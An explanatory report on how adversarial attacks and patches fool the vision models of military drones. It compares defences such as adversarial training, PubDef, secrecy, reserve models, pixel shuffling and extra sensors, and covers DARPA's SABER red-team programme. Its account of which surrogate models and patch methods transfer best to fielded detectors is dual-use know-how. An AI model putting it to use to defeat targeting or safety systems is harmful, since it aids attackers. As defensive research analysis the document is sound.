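Fine-tuning can easily destroy this inherited robustness. Hua and colleagues fine-tuned robust backbones with and without adversarial examples to estimate how much of the final model's resistance to attack came from the backbone. The backbone accounted for 87% of the resistance when they retrained only the head on Caltech256, but only 1% when they retrained every weight of a Swin transformer. An army that downloads a robust backbone and fully fine-tunes it on ordinary drone footage should expect little protection, even though full fine-tuning often leaves the weaknesses of an ordinary backbone in place.

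One remedy is to train the head alone on adversarial examples first, then the rest of the network. Compared with starting from a random head, this raised accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on clean pictures and 2.4 points under attack, averaged over five datasets and several fine-tuning methods.

Those were white-box attacks, which are harder to resist than the transferred attacks the army would face. Even old robust models do very well against transferred attacks when the changes to the image are small. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) report that LGV, one of the strongest transfer attacks, succeeded 87% of the time against an ordinary ImageNet model but only 2% of the time against an adversarially trained one from 2020. More recent defences improved little on that result.

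Adversarial training lowers accuracy when nobody is attacking. On ImageNet, the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 scores 63%, compared with 80% for an ordinary one. If a drone's detector lost a similar share of its correct answers, it would miss more than a fifth of the vehicles it now finds. Few armies would accept that loss to guard against an attack they have never seen.

### Training against the public models

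Adversarial training is demanding partly because it prepares a model for attackers who have its weights. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) argue in *PubDef* that owners can keep weights secret and block attacks that rely on many queries, which leaves attacks computed on public models as the main threat. PubDef defends only against those attacks, and it assumes that the attacker can download every public model for the task but cannot train a new one.

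One study treats defense against transferred attacks as a game in which the attacker chooses a surrogate model and an attack method, the defender chooses which model to use, and the defender's payoff is that model's accuracy. In a small version, the attacker had four surrogates and the defender had four models, each trained to resist attacks from one of those surrogates. A defender who always used the same model would lose to an attacker who picked a surrogate that model wasn't trained to resist, so the defender should choose at random. When both sides played as well as possible, the defender's accuracy was 73%.

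A single model trained on attacks from all four surrogates did much better, keeping between 90% and 96% accuracy whichever surrogate the attacker chose. Its training minimises

L(f(x), y) + Σ πᵢ L(f(xᵢ), y),

where xᵢ is the picture after an attack computed on surrogate i, and πᵢ is how often the defender expects that attack. The defender no longer has to guess which surrogate the attacker will use.

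For the full test, Sitawarin and colleagues combined 24 public models with 11 attack methods, which gave 264 attacks. They trained PubDef on only three or four of these, using surrogates that had themselves been trained in different ways. The table gives accuracy on clean pictures and then under the most damaging of the 264 attacks:

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
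| None | 96.3%, then 0% | 81.5%, then 0% | 80.4%, then 0% |
| Best adversarial training | 85.3%, then 68.8% | 68.8%, then 32.8% | 63.0%, then 36.2% |
| PubDef | 96.1%, then 88.6% | 76.2%, then 50.8% | 78.6%, then 63.0% |

PubDef was more accurate than adversarial training with and without an attack. It also takes about half as long to train, because the owner computes the attacks once and reuses them. Attacks left out of training lowered the model's accuracy by at most 7.6 points more than attacks included in training. This is encouraging for an army that cannot prepare for every public detector.

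PubDef's protection disappears if the attacker gets the model's weights, since a white-box attack reduced its accuracy to 0%. One captured drone with readable weights could therefore undo the defence. Sitawarin and colleagues also acknowledge that a well-funded attacker could train a private surrogate. A state could certainly do so, and because the code is public, it could also train its own PubDef model to attack. No independent group appears to have retested the defence since 2023.

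The study covers only slight changes to whole images. To adapt its method to patches, an army could compute adversarial patches on several public detectors, paste them onto vehicles in its training frames, and train its own detector to find the vehicles anyway. This would take few resources to try, and the sensible test would use patches computed on detectors left out of the training.

### Do published defences help attackers?

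An adversary can also download a robust backbone from a public website. In December 2025, Awad and colleagues found that adversarially trained models make better surrogates, which suggests that publishing them could put other people's models at risk. They tested eight small surrogates on sixteen larger targets. Transfer was strongest between adversarially trained convolutional networks, where the attacks left the targets with 9% accuracy.

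They attribute this to the image features the networks use. On a photograph of an ostrich, an ordinary network relied largely on feather texture and patches of background, while its adversarially trained version relied on the head, body and legs. Any network that recognises ostriches probably uses those parts, so a change that disrupts them should fool many models.

But the advantage depends on how much the attacker changes the image. Awad and colleagues allowed changes of 16 brightness levels out of 255, although they had trained the robust models to resist only 2. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports a similar result at 16 levels. A basic attack fooled ordinary models 79% of the time when computed on a robust Swin transformer, and 6% when computed on an ordinary ResNet-50. At 4 levels, however, attacks computed on a robust ResNet-50 fooled an ordinary one only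 6% of the time. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* also used 4 levels, on ImageNet, and found that ordinary surrogates lowered the accuracy of ordinary targets by 33 points on average, compared with 8 for a typical robust surrogate.

A patch changes the pixels it covers by much more than 16 levels, so an adversary who prints patches might well benefit from a robust surrogate, but none of these studies tested patches. If the army's own model is robust, the adversary has a clearer reason to use a robust surrogate, but Djilani and colleagues found that doing so raised attack success by only 6.5 points on average. That gain is small compared with the protection the army would get from the same training, so the risk of helping attackers is a weak argument against publishing robust backbones.

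Defences that clean an image before the model sees it seem to share weaknesses as well. Some compress or blur the image, while others use a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to redraw it without the attacker's changes. In *Shared Vulnerabilities*, one diffusion cleaner reduced the success of an ordinary attack from 100% to 6%. When the attacker computed the attack through a different diffusion cleaner, success against the first rose to 64%, and success against JPEG compression reached 82%. However, the attacker had the exact classifier behind the cleaner, so the result shows only that an unfamiliar cleaner gives little protection to a known model. An attacker would not fully know an army's model.

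### How much does secrecy help?

Zhang and colleagues at RAND advise protecting training data and model details, but this is harder to do for a model built from public parts. An adversary can easily guess some of the details and can download every likely YOLO version.

In Mamede and colleagues' face experiments, matching the target's backbone raised attack success by 13 to 22 percentage points, which gives a rough idea of how much a defender gains by hiding the backbone. An adversary that picks one of four equally likely candidates would lose three-quarters of that advantage on average, or about 10 to 17 points. It can recover some of this by computing the attack on all four together. Private training images are harder to guess than the backbone, although the adversary can photograph its own vehicles.

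*On the Trade-Off* puts a value on hiding one fact, which is whether the owner has defended the model at all. Suppose that both sides know these error rates for an attack called VNI-FGSM on ImageNet:

| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.2% | 30.0% |
| Defended | 34.8% | 36.4% |

If the owner openly uses a defended model, the attacker chooses a defended surrogate and the error rate is 36.4%. If the owner secretly uses an undefended model 22% of the time, the attacker can't raise the error rate above 36.1% with either surrogate, an improvement of a third of a percentage point for the owner. Across nine attacks and two datasets, the improvement from secrecy was never more than about one point, and in seven of the 18 cases it was zero.

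Those figures don't measure the effect of hiding the weights, which matters much more, especially for a model protected by PubDef. But any secrecy also stops outside researchers from finding weaknesses before an enemy does.

### Reserve models and shuffled pixels

RAND tested a way to recover after an enemy steals a model's weights. An army divides its training images into equal parts, trains a separate model on each part, and fields one of the models. If it learns that the fielded model's weights have leaked, it switches to one of the others.

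The trouble is that each model learns from fewer images. On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained on all the data kept 18% accuracy under an attack by someone who knew nothing about it, while three models trained on a third of the data each kept 10% to 12%. The single model would keep only 8% if the enemy had its weights. If p is the chance of a leak, its expected accuracy under attack is therefore

18 − 10p percent.

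This is lower than the reserves' roughly 11% only if p is above about 70%. Zhang and colleagues similarly recommend reserves only when a white-box attack is very likely.

Dividing the images may be unnecessary. In the same experiments, an attacker who had the training data but guessed the wrong architecture reduced the target's accuracy to 16%. A stolen model is in effect a surrogate trained on the army's data, so a reserve model with a different architecture, trained on all the images, might also keep about 16% accuracy. RAND did not test this, and the differences in accuracy are small, but it would require only the time to train a second model.

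RAND also tried rearranging the pixels of every image in a secret order before the classifier saw them, which breaks up the attacker's patch. Zhang and colleagues report that this made attacks much less effective however much the attacker knew about the model, but they give no figure for accuracy under attack. Shuffling also reduced the model's accuracy by 20 percent, because convolutional networks recognise objects from patterns of neighbouring pixels, and shuffling breaks up a tank's outline too.

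The drawbacks would probably be greater for a drone. Its detector has to locate objects as well as name them, and public weights are of little use once shuffling has separated neighbouring pixels. The drone would also have to carry the secret shuffling order, so an enemy that captured one and decrypted its data could shuffle its own images in the same way.

### Checking at several scales and with other sensors

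A defender can also accept that a patch will sometimes fool the detector and add other ways to detect the vehicle. RAND proposes analysing each image at several sizes, using a separate model for each size, and combining the results. As the image shrinks, a patch blurs sooner than the vehicle's outline, so a patch that works at one size may fail at another. If the models disagree, a person can check the image. For users who cannot run several models, RAND recommends one that recognises targets from as few pixels as possible, which forces the enemy to use a larger patch.

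RAND did not test this combination. How well it works would depend on whether the models make the same mistakes. Suppose two models each miss a patched tank 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss it 36% of the time, but if their errors always coincide, both miss it 60% of the time. Two detectors fine-tuned from the same COCO weights would probably be closer to the 60% case. Running a second model also adds false alarms and takes up processing time on a small computer.

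A different kind of sensor, such as a thermal camera or a radar, should be less likely to be fooled by the same attack, and RAND considers combining sensors one of the best protections. A large reconnaissance drone can often carry a second sensor, but adding one to a cheap strike drone could cost more than the module that recognises targets.

If the army discovers a patch that fools its detector, it can train the detector on pictures of that patch. RAND's radar detector regained almost all of its lost score this way after metal reflectors had confused it. Zhang and colleagues compare the contest with electronic warfare in the Second World War, when it mattered how quickly each side noticed that a device no longer worked and replaced it. They expect a software fix to take days or weeks to develop and hours to install. Noticing the problem could take much longer, because a detector that misses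 a tank raises no alarm. The army would have to check samples of its footage by hand, or compare what its drones reported with what its soldiers later found.

### What have official tests found?

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, has funded work on these defences for years. Its GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) developed general defences and released software for testing them. This work helped researchers compare methods but did not show how fielded weapons would perform.

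*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness* describes DARPA's plan, under a newer programme called SABER, to build a model "red team", a group that attacks its own side's systems to expose their weaknesses. It states that nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, and that the risks to AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". Nathaniel Bastian, the army officer who manages the programme, told DARPA that there is no well-developed way to assess systems already in use.

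According to AFCEA, an American association for military communications and electronics, SABER begins with four months of planning, then has a nine-month stage with four exercises, including repeated tests on unmanned ground vehicles. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the red team must consider several sensors at once. The test platforms include a ground vehicle with colour cameras and lidar, which measures distance with a laser, and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. The red team will combine specialists in physical patterns with specialists in hacking, so it could steal a model's weights and then use them to compute a patch.

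DARPA also plans to vary how much the red team knows about the system under test, to learn how much each level of access helps. If the red team received only the public backbone in some exercises and the final weights in others, the results would measure the risk from public parts more directly than any published study has. DARPA does not appear to have released any results.
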